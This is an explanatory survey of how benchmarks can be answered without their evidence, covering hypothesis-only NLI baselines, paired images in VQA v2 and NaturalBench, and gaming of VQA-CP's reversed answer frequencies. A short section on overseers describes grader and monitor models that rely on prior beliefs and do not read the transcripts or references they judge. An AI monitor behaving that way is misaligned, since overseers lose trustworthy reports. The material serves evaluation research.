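# Designing tests where a model can only succeed by using the evidence it is given

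## What it means for a test to require its evidence

Many tests of AI models supply evidence with each question, such as a passage, an image, a transcript or a patient's record, and the designers intend this evidence to settle the answer. A high score then counts as a sign that the model can read a passage or interpret an image. But the score doesn't show this if the model could have reached the same answers without the evidence. Since at least 2015, researchers in computer vision and language processing have built tests that, to varying degrees, prevent models from answering without the evidence, and the same methods now help check models that grade or monitor other models.

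*FEVER* (2018) is a collection of claims that a model must check against sentences from Wikipedia. One claim is "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers", and the passage given with it is "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." The model must choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", and the correct verdict is "refuted". A model could reach that verdict without the passage in at least three ways.

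The model may remember the fact. Knowledge that a model retains from training and can state without any evidence is called parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The model may also react to the wording of the claim. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims went with the verdict "refuted", because the people who wrote the false claims had often negated a true one. Or the model may simply give the most common verdict. Schuster and colleagues drew 239 items for closer study, including this one, and the right verdict for 140 of them was "refuted", so always answering "refuted" would be right 59% of the time. The most common verdict can differ between parts of a dataset, though. In the training portion of *FEVER*, 80,035 of 145,449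 claims are supported, so a model that had learned there to always answer "supported" would get Johnson wrong. The test portion has 3,333 claims for each verdict, so always giving the same one has no advantage.

Each of these is a shortcut, a way to the right answer that skips the reasoning the test should measure. Schuster and colleagues trained a language model on the claims alone, and it got 61.7% of verdicts right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. To see how much of this was memory, they trained a simpler model twice, once with word representations that carried some knowledge of the world and once with random ones. The scores were 57.3% and 54.1%, so most of the advantage over a fixed verdict came from patterns in the claims. Current models store far more knowledge than word representations do, so memory probably accounts for a larger share of their advantage. Poliak,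 Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, are more lenient towards knowledge of the world than towards statistical quirks of a dataset, and allow that such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. Both are a problem for a test meant to measure the use of evidence.

Let Q be the question, E the evidence and Y the right answer. Q covers everything the model receives apart from the evidence, so here it includes the claim, the instructions and the list of verdicts. An evidence-blind predictor is any system, real or hypothetical, whose answer stays the same whatever text or image replaces E. It may still use all of Wikipedia and every statistical pattern in the test set.

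### The test and the model

Researchers sometimes confuse whether a test can be passed without E, which is a property of the test, with whether a given model used E when it took the test, which is a fact about the model's behaviour. A high score from a single evidence-blind predictor is enough to show that the test can be passed without E. It doesn't show whether another model used E, because a model given both a give-away phrase and a passage may still rely on the passage.

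Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, found that a model mostly used its evidence even though it could often have answered without it. They studied natural language inference, a task in which the model reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. On the dataset they used, a baseline model that saw only the hypothesis reached 70%, against 91% for a model with the full input. Srikanth and Rudinger picked items that simple cues could solve and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she walks the ox through a green field, but follows from one in which the ox carries her across the Sahara. The full-input model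 had trained on the ordinary data, which contained the cues. It still got between 76% and 90% of the edited items right in five of the six directions of label change, and 42% in the sixth, where a neutral hypothesis became one that followed from the premise.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six visual benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. This is a serious finding about the benchmarks, but it does not establish that the models ignore images when they have them.

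A model can use evidence that was absent from its training. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, trained a small vision-language model on geometry problems with a blank gray canvas in place of every diagram. When tested with the real diagrams, it scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the untrained model, about half the gain from training with real diagrams. The gain shrank to about 3 points when the test had no images, so most of the improvement depended on seeing the diagrams.

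### Two items with the same question

A test designer can rule out success without the evidence by pairing items that share the same Q but have different evidence, E₁ and E₂, and different right answers, Y₁ and Y₂. For example, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second passage that supports the claim about Johnson: "He played for the Giants and no other team."

An evidence-blind predictor cannot distinguish the two items, so it answers Y₁ with the same probability p on both. Since an answer cannot be both Y₁ and Y₂, it answers Y₂ with probability at most 1 − p. Its expected number of correct answers over the two items is therefore at most p + (1 − p) = 1, an average of at most 1/2 per item. More knowledge about Johnson or the dataset does not help, because it does not reveal which passage the predictor has been given.

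If we count only the pairs in which both answers are right, a deterministic predictor scores zero because it gives the same answer twice. A predictor that chooses at random, independently each time, gets both right with probability at most p(1 − p). This product equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so its maximum is 1/4, when p is 1/2.

The argument needs two conditions. First, no reply may count as correct for both items, a condition that Ye and colleagues state explicitly in their proof of the deterministic case. Second, the model must receive the items separately, because a predictor with access to its first reply could give the opposite reply to the second item and get both right half the time.

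The idea is about a decade old. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2015) asked online workers to rearrange clip-art scenes so that the answer to a yes-or-no question flipped. Teney, Liu and van den Hengel (2016), in *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering*, pointed out that a model guessing the usual answer would be right on about half of these scenes but never on both scenes in a pair. The answer doesn't have to be yes or no. For one of their plots, Ye and colleagues ask for the x-coordinate of the lowest point, which is at (−1, −1) in one version and (6, −1) in the other. The two versions are otherwise identical.

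With 100 pairs, or 200 items, the expected scores look like this:

| Predictor | Items right (of 200) | Pairs right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives one of the two right answers, the same one both times | 100 | 0 |
| Favours one answer with probability 0.8 | 100 | 16 |
| Tosses a coin between the two answers | 100 | 25 |
| Follows the evidence in 40 pairs, repeats one right answer in the other 60 | 140 | 40 |
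| Right on 70% of items, with errors scattered independently | 140 | 49 |

The first three predictors are evidence-blind, and each scores 50% on items. The fourth scores 70%, even though its answer stayed the same in 60 of the 100 pairs when the evidence changed. You can't see this from item accuracy alone, because an item accuracy of *a*, if above one half, is compatible with any pair accuracy from 2*a* − 1 to *a*. A predictor that gets 70% of items right could therefore get both items right in anywhere from 40 to 70 of the pairs. Luck is a smaller worry, because the coin-tosser averages 25 pairs with a standard deviation of about 4, so it would be very unlikely to reach 40.

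An evidence-blind predictor can score even higher when questions aren't paired. If each question appears once and the usual answer is right for 80% of them, the predictor can score 80% by always giving the usual answer.

Real models show the same gap between the two scores. *NaturalBench* (2024) asks each question about two photographs with different right answers. The smaller version of BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, got 56.2% of items right, a little better than chance. It got both photographs right for only 14.0% of questions, while coin tosses would average 25%. These figures imply that it got exactly one photograph right for about 84% of questions, as happens when a model gives the same answer for both. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 86.1% on items and 73.4% on pairs, so it still got exactly one photograph right for about a quarter of questions.

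A model can fail a pair even if the evidence had an effect inside it. *NaturalBench* adjusted the decision threshold so that GPT-4o had to give different answers to the two photographs, and its pair score rose from 65.0% to 94.0%. Chance is 50% under that rule, but the rise is still large. The model had usually registered which photograph fitted which answer, but a general preference for certain answers had hidden this.

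### Cues inside the evidence

The pair argument excludes predictors that ignore E, but not those that react to something superficial in E. For the Johnson items, a crude rule could check whether the passage contains the word "Lakers", then reverse the verdict if the claim contains "not". This gets both passages right. Schuster and colleagues used a stricter design that also pairs the same two passages with the opposite claim, that Johnson did play for the Lakers. The rule gets all four combinations right, but it would fail on a passage saying that Johnson turned the Lakers down.

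Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme example of a test that requires its evidence. They copied each language-inference item three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with that label ("Entailment", "Neutral" or "Contradiction"). A model that sees only the hypothesis can do no better than chance on this dataset, while one that sees the premise can get every item right without understanding a sentence. In a second version, they encoded the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis, so that neither word revealed the label alone.

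Ordinary data contain milder forms of this. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. Given the noun "camera", it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction without reading the rest of the premise, apparently because the training data had so many children smiling at cameras. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Their contrast sets are made by experts, who make small edits to examples that change the right answer. Passing such a set does not prove that a model has no faults, although failing it reveals one. A designer can still make superficial cues harder to find by keeping most of the wording of E and changing only the fact that matters.

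### Five interventions

Researchers have five main ways to interfere with an item.

- They remove E, in whole or in part, and see how much of the score survives.
- They swap E for material from another item, or for a false substitute, and check whether the answer follows.
- They alter E with a small edit that changes Y, leaving Q alone.
- They invent E, writing about people or events that no training text describes, so that parametric knowledge has nothing to offer.
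- They disguise the item by hiding the names that might trigger a memory, while the informative content of E stays in place.

Removing the evidence mainly shows whether the test requires it. Swapping or altering the evidence reveals more about the model, because it shows whether the answer changes when the evidence does. Removal is easy to misread as a measure of the model's behaviour. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, point out that deleting a block of evidence also changes the prompt's length and format. They run positive controls, which are items with a decisive line of evidence, to confirm that their method can detect evidence use.

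### Overseers

An overseer is a model or person that grades, judges or monitors another model's work. Its evidence may be a reference answer, a transcript or a reasoning trace, and its easiest shortcut is to rely on what it already believes instead. Accuracy cannot distinguish an overseer that reads the evidence from one that does not when the evidence agrees with those beliefs. For example, a monitor that approves 1,000 transcripts without reading them scores 98% if 20 are bad, even though it misses all 20.

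Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether graders use the reference answer by replacing it with a wrong one that the grader still had to apply. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded slightly more accurately than GPT-5 with the original references (98.5% versus 97.6%). With random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 49.8% and GPT-5's to 95.3%.

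## Natural language inference: the test given without the premise

In natural language inference, the premise is the evidence, and a model labels the hypothesis "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Two large datasets dominated research on the task in 2018. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from 2015, has more than half a million sentence pairs, and its premises are Flickr photo captions. MultiNLI followed with premises from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

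Paid online workers wrote the hypotheses for both. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The worker therefore knew each sentence's label before writing it, which affected the wording.

### Cues from the writing task

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. For the true sentence, the worker dropped some detail and wrote that there were at least three people on the dock. For the possible one, the worker added a motive, writing that the woman was providing for her family. For the false one, the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

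Each of these is a sound test item, but thousands of other hypotheses were written in the same way. "Nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction, and so did "sleeping", which rules out almost anything else a person might do in a photograph. Causes, purposes and words like "favorite" became signs of a neutral label. The instructions probably contributed, since their example turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Length also helps predict the label, since about half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artifacts, because they come from the way people produced the data.

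To see how well a model could do with these cues, they trained fastText, a simple classifier based on single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI right, while always choosing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set whose genres also appear in training, against 35.4% for the most common label, and 52.3% against 35.2% on the test set with new genres.

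Gururangan and colleagues then divided each test set into easy items, which fastText got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. DIIN, the strongest of the three full-input models they retrained, scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap suggests this, but a model that only reproduced fastText's answers would get every hard item wrong. DIIN got nearly three quarters of them right, so it had probably learned a good deal from the premises as well.

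Later models narrowed the gap. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, scored 91.7% on SNLI and 82.7% on the same hard items. They also made a stricter hard set, in which every telltale phrase points to a wrong label. In one item, the premise describes a bare-chested man and the hypothesis mentions "a gentleman with no chest hair". In the training data, hypotheses containing "no" are labelled contradiction 82.7% of the time, but here the right label is entailment. RoBERTa got 75.8% of these items right, compared with 98.9% on items where the phrases pointed to the right label.

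### Ten datasets

Also in 2018, Poliak and colleagues proposed the hypothesis-only baseline as a routine check and ran it on ten datasets. Their neural classifier beat the most common label on six and tied with it on four:

| Dataset | Pairs (approx.) | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI (same genres) | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
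| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses specifically for the dataset. The hypothesis-only model scored twice as high as always guessing the most common label on SNLI and more than 50% higher on MultiNLI, compared with about a third higher on SPR. In the other eight datasets, the hypotheses came from older datasets or automatic methods, and Poliak and colleagues found no clear relation between how the hypotheses were produced and how well the model did. The four datasets where the model tied with guessing the most common label are the four smallest, though, so it may have had too few examples to learn the cues.

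On SPR, the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result of 80.6%. A typical SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing". Judges usually know what they dismiss, so some of the model's score may reflect ordinary knowledge of the world.

### Running and reading the baseline

The scores from 2018 are now history, but researchers still use the procedure. The first two steps below follow Feng and colleagues.

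1. Choose the part of the input to leave out, and delete it from every item in the training and test portions.
2. Train a new model on the reduced training portion. A model that has only seen complete items may fail just because an empty premise is unfamiliar.
3. Test the new model and compare it with the most common label. A score of 60% would be striking on SNLI, but on ADD-1 it would be far worse than a fixed answer.
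4. Find the cues. For each word *w* and label *l*, compute *p*(*l*|*w*), the share of hypotheses containing *w* that have label *l*.
5. Keep the items the baseline gets wrong as a hard subset, and report the scores of full-input models on it separately.

The fourth step needs some care with rare words. A word that occurs once always has a probability of 1 for some label, so Liu and colleagues ignored phrases with fewer than 50 occurrences. Giving too much weight to frequency causes the opposite problem. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that a standard measure ranked "in the" as the top two-word sign of contradiction in SNLI, although only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions. He replaced the raw count with its logarithm:

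score(*w*, *l*) = log count(*w*, *l*) × log [*p*(*l*|*w*) / *p*(*l*)]

"Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction, and scores about 8.2 (log 1,784 × log 3). "In the" scores about 2.2.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy items from the training data as well can create new artifacts. If a designer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with "no" are mostly neutral or entailed, and the word becomes a cue for those labels. Deletion also removes useful examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal. When Liu and colleagues removed the training items with strong cues, leaving 44% of the data, an older model called InferSent improved from 58.9% to 61.5% on their hard items but fell from 84.5% to 80.9% overall.

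A full-input model may still use the premise even when a baseline without the premise scores high, so Srikanth and Rudinger call these baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended their work to more tasks and datasets, and found that full-input models do sometimes rely on only part of the input, depending on the task and the data.

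### Why a low score proves less

A hypothesis-only baseline can find only those cues that are in the hypothesis. In the code-word dataset by Feng and colleagues, the label depends on the combination of a word in the premise and a word in the hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
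| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines both fail, while a model with both inputs can look up every answer.

SNLI has natural cues of this kind, such as the last noun of the premise. When Feng and colleagues added that noun to the input of their hypothesis-only model, it solved about 15% of the items that had seemed hard. For the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys", the premise's last noun was "train". The most similar training items with that noun were about children with toy trains and were labelled entailment.

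Word overlap is another such cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A later test called HANS includes pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. For example, the lawyer thanks the judge in the premise, and the judge thanks the lawyer in the hypothesis. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that after ordinary training, BERT, another pretrained language model, got only 9.5% of such non-entailed items right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible labels.

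Researchers still read too much into low scores. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 77–88% with the premise and 21–29% without it, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. The drop shows that the two models tested needed the premise to do well. It doesn't show that the dataset requires reasoning over both sentences, because a cue may span both. Its robustness against simple artifacts is also uncertain, because the models were general instruction-tuned ones and had no opportunity to learn the dataset's cues unless they had trained on its hypotheses.

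### Data written by language models

Language models can now write hypotheses far more cheaply than people can. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the instructions given to SNLI's workers, along with a third of the training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral 7B's, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

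The models' writing was more repetitive than the workers'. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, found that ten words were enough for a simple classifier to get over 60% right on each model's data. Checking items one at a time would not have revealed these patterns. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

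More careful prompting has not removed the problem. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, used Google's Gemini Pro to build INLI, a dataset that separates implied from explicit entailment. In an early version, nearly all contradictions contained negation, so the team had Gemini make all the hypotheses for a premise by editing the same sentence, and then paraphrase most of them. A hypothesis-only model still scored 59.5%, when chance is 25% because INLI has four equally common labels. That lead over chance is almost as large as on SNLI, although Havaldar and colleagues take the score as a sign of few artifacts because it is similar to the scores on older datasets.

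The same audit found 70.9% for SNLI and 64.2% for MultiNLI. The MultiNLI figure is well above the 2018 results, probably because a much larger model can find subtler cues. A baseline score is therefore only a lower limit on what a model could achieve without the evidence.

Researchers now run similar checks on other kinds of tests. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a model that chose between a true and a false answer in TruthfulQA-v2, a test of common misconceptions, without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

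### Training against the cues

New training methods still target SNLI's artifacts. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gave less weight to training items on which a hypothesis-only model was confident. Accuracy only fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, while the share of answers that matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. This share needs careful reading because two models also agree when both are right. Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in the results table. Only the lower figure is consistent with 45.0% agreement, because a model with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree with a 57.7% one on at least 46.8% of items.

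Removing one cue can also make some answers worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves this for a simple linear model. Suppose the real evidence has a weight of 2, a negation cue has a weight of 3 and a length cue has a weight of 2. On an item where negation misleads and length happens to help, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, which is positive, so the model is right. Without the length cue, the total is −1, and the model is wrong. In this model, accuracy on the worst-affected group of items never falls as training removes more cues, but accuracy on other groups can.

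Another approach keeps the cue but makes it useless. Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite SNLI premises so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model that ignores the premise can get at most half of the items in such pairs right. On 468 pairs, a hypothesis-only model got 49.3% of items right, but never both items in a pair. A small model given the full input got 81.6% of items right, but only 63.5% of pairs. Further training on a mixture of rewritten pairs and ordinary items raised its pair accuracy to 81.0% and lowered its accuracy on the original SNLI by only one point, to 88.4%. However, the same language model wrote the new premises for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from patterns in its writing.

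## Visual question answering: paired images and changed answer frequencies

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, so the image is the evidence. For *VQA*, Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) had online workers write about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. They told the workers to write questions that would stump an imaginary smart robot, that anyone looking at the picture could easily answer, and that required the image. Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer gets full credit if at least three of the ten gave it, and partial credit if one or two did.

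A model that saw only the questions still scored 50.4%, against 57.8% for the same kind of model with the image. Always answering "yes" scored 29.7%. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) gave some of the reasons in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those starting with "How many". For questions starting with "Do you see a", a model could score 87% by answering "yes" without reading the rest. The workers who wrote the questions could see the image, and people seldom ask about something like a clock tower unless they can see one.

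The value of the image varied greatly between question types. These are the scores of a simple model that represents the question by its most common words, next to those of people who had to guess without the picture:

| Question begins | Model, question only | Model, with image | People, question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there | 86.5% | 86.4% | 72.5% |
| How many | 43.8% | 40.3% | 30.5% |
| What color | 33.4% | 43.5% | 28.7% |
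| What animal | 23.1% | 59.7% | 17.7% |
| What sport | 38.0% | 81.1% | 17.9% |

The question-only model scored higher than people in every row, although it surely had less common sense. It had learned which answers were frequent in this dataset, which people had no way to know.

### A similar image with a different answer

A model could guess answers from the wording of the questions. The answer to questions starting with "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not have prevented this, so Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers question by question, in three steps. The result is known as VQA v2.

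1. For each image, they found the 24 most similar images in the collection, using the internal features of an image-recognition network.
2. A worker saw these 24 images with the question and its answer, and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer was different. "What is the woman doing?" needs another picture with a woman in it.
3. Ten new workers answered the question for the chosen image, and their most common answer became the right one.

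This produced about 479,000 pairs. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable image. Images of bananas that aren't yellow, for instance, are hard to find. In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers settled on the same answer as for the original image, so the pair did not work as intended.

These gaps weaken the guarantee that pairs normally give. Of every 100 original questions, 78 gained a second image, which makes 178 items. An evidence-blind predictor that somehow knew one right answer to each question would get 100 of them right, or 56% instead of 50%. The failed pairs and the partial credit raise this limit a little further. The actual question-only model was well below it:

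| Model | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Basic model with image | 54.4% | 47.6% | 51.6% |
| HieCoAtt | 57.1% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| MCB | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

Every model's accuracy fell by six or seven points on the balanced test. For MCB, which had won the 2016 competition on the original dataset, the drop was largest on yes-or-no questions, from 81.2% to 70.4%. Training on the balanced data recovered much of the lost accuracy. It also increased the benefit of seeing the image, as MCB's lead over the question-only model rose from 12.2 points on the original data to 16.1 on the balanced data. The balanced training set was about twice as large, but the lead was still 14.6 points with a balanced training set of the original size.

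Goyal and colleagues also used the pairs to measure how often a model changed its answer when the image changed. HieCoAtt, trained on the original data, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs and got both right in 13.5%. When trained on balanced data like the test data, it gave the same answer in 49.4% of pairs and got both right in 17.7%.

### Reversed answer frequencies

VQA v2 made the common answers less dominant, but their frequencies remained similar in training and test, so a model could still gain accuracy by favoring answers that were common in training. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), a dataset whose answer frequencies differ between training and test, so that favoring those answers lowers accuracy. VQA-CP is the standard example of a counterfactual split, and *The Artificial Intelligence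 Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, still lists it as the successor to VQA for studying bias.

Agrawal and colleagues reused existing questions. They merged the training and validation portions of the data and grouped the questions by their first few words and their right answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but not if the dog is black. They then assigned each whole group to either training or test. To avoid testing models on unfamiliar words, they chose training groups that covered as many of the words in the test groups as possible. The version made from VQA v2 has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions, and 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training.

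In a milder, invented example of such a split, 80% of the "What color" questions in training have the answer "white" and 20% have the answer "black", and the test reverses these frequencies. A model that always says "white" scores 80% on new questions with the training frequencies but 20% on the test. A model that reads the image correctly for a share *s* of the questions and says "white" for the rest scores *s* + 0.8(1 − *s*) with the training frequencies and *s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) on the test. The difference is 0.6(1 − *s*), so the score drops more when the model uses the image less. If *s* is one half, the score drops from 90% to 60%.

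Answer frequencies change more in VQA-CP because whole groups of questions go to either training or test. Giving the most common training answer for each question type should therefore score zero, but it scores 8.8% because the ten workers sometimes disagreed and the scoring gives credit for minority answers.

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model separately on the ordinary VQA v2 split and on the new one. The question-only model scored 43.0% on the ordinary split and 16.0% on the new one. SAN, a widely used model at the time, fell from 52.0% to 25.0%, and MCB fell from 59.7% to 36.3%. On the new split, MCB scored 41.0% on yes-or-no questions, worse than random guessing. Its accuracy fell much less on questions with other answers, such as colours and objects, from 51.8% to 40.6%.

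The models still used the images despite these large drops. MCB led the question-only model by 16.7 points on the ordinary split and by 20.4 points on the new one, so the image helped at least as much as before. But the answer patterns the models had learned in training now biased them toward wrong answers.

Agrawal and colleagues also built a model based on SAN, called GVQA, which recognises what is in the image and separately works out what kind of answer the question needs. GVQA scored 31.3% on the new split, better than SAN, but 48.2% on ordinary VQA v2, a few points worse than SAN.

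### Gaming the reversal

Other researchers soon raised scores on VQA-CP, to 52.0% by 2020. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that much of this progress could have come without models using the image any better. Answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training, and most of the methods exploited this, whether or not their designers intended it.

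The invented colour example makes the problem clear:

| Predictor | Training frequencies (80% white) | Test frequencies (20% white) |
|---|---|---|
| Always says "white" | 80% | 20% |
| Follows the image half the time, otherwise says "white" | 90% | 60% |
| Always says "black" | 20% | 80% |
| Guesses at random, "black" with probability 0.8 | 32% | 68% |

Someone who knows about the reversal can always answer "black" and beat the model that looks at half of the images. A known reversal is therefore also a shortcut, because the question still predicts the answer in the test, but in the opposite direction from training. Knowing how the designer built the test gives no such advantage with paired images, because each of the two answers is right for one image in the pair.

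Teney and colleagues tried this on the real dataset with a program that never used the image. It matched the first few words of a question to a question type, counted how often each answer occurred for that type in training, and then guessed at random, giving rarer answers a higher probability. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions and 49.3% on number questions, while the best results among nine published methods were 72.8% and 31.1%. On all other questions it scored almost zero, because there were too many possible answers to guess from.

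They also took an ordinary trained model and blocked its top-ranked answer, which raised its score on yes-or-no questions from 43.0% to 82.4%. On 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where the answer frequencies were not reversed, the same change lowered that score from 79.5% to 44.1%.

Researchers could benefit from the reversal without intending to. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so most of them tuned their methods on the test set, where any setting that pushed a model away from the answers common in training looked like an improvement. Teney and colleagues reproduced this by penalizing a model for giving the right answer when the real image was replaced with a random one. With a strong penalty, the model reached 55.4% on the test, higher than any published method in their comparison, but its score on the held-out questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%.

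The usual check missed this drawback. To see whether their methods still worked on ordinary data, researchers trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2 and tested it there. But "yes" and "no" are about equally common in VQA v2, so reversing their frequencies would change little. In that check, the strong penalty appeared to lower the score by only 2.7 points.

Some of the progress was probably real. When Teney and colleagues trained and tested only on questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, a moderate penalty raised the test score from 46.0% to 48.0% and lowered the held-out score from 59.1% to 56.9%. The gain in overall scores was much larger.

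Teney and colleagues still considered VQA-CP useful, but recommended that researchers test the same trained model on both the reversed test and the 8,000 held-out questions, and concentrate on the questions that are hard to guess. They also recommended tuning the baselines as carefully as the new method and averaging small differences over several training runs. For future datasets, they suggested several splits with different kinds of changes, so that no single trick would work on all of them. They also suggested including altered questions or images to test whether a model's answer changes when it should.

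### Two images and two questions

*NaturalBench* returns to paired images and adds a second question. Suppose one photograph shows a seated man with a standing dog, and another shows a standing man with a seated dog:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the man sitting? | yes | no |
| Is the dog sitting? | no | yes |

A model that gives the same answer to a question whichever photograph it is shown gets two of the four items right, and so does a model that gives the same answer to both questions about a photograph. The strictest score, group accuracy, counts only the groups in which all four answers are right, so both strategies score zero. Tossing a coin for each item gets all four right in one group out of 16 on average, or 6.3%.

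The designers needed far less human work than Goyal and colleagues. They searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs in which an older model, such as CLIP, matched one photograph with the other's caption. They gave the two captions to ChatGPT and asked for one question whose answer was "yes" for the first caption and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. Two people answered each question from the photographs, and the designers kept the question only if they agreed. The main results cover 7,600 items.

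To check the design, they trained GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers without any images, and it scored at chance on the other half. On six earlier benchmarks, GPT-3.5 trained the same way scored well above chance, sometimes as high as a model trained with the images.

People got 92.1% of the groups right. OpenAI's o3, from 2025, scored highest of the models compared, with 55.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 47.3% and GPT-4o with 39.6%. Much of the gap between the models and people comes from requiring four right answers at once. o3 got 86.1% of single items right, and a model with that accuracy and independent errors would get 0.861⁴, or about 55%, of the groups right. So o3's group score does not by itself suggest that it ignored the photographs. Newer frontier models probably do better.

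Open models with around 8 billion parameters still scored low in 2026. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, measured 30.3% for Qwen3-VL and 31.1% for InternVL3.5. The published training and test portions shared 406 images, so they tested only on pairs whose images never appeared in training. Fine-tuning on other pairs from the benchmark raised Qwen3-VL's score to 38.9%. Adding a training objective that rewards the right answer more on its own image than on the other image in the pair raised it further, to 39.8%.

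Scores also depend on whether the question comes before or after the image. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL got 35.1% of groups right when the question came after the image and 27.0% when it came before. An older model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first, so it scored 0% on *NaturalBench* groups but 50% on POPE, a yes-or-no test about the objects in a picture, scored by ordinary accuracy.

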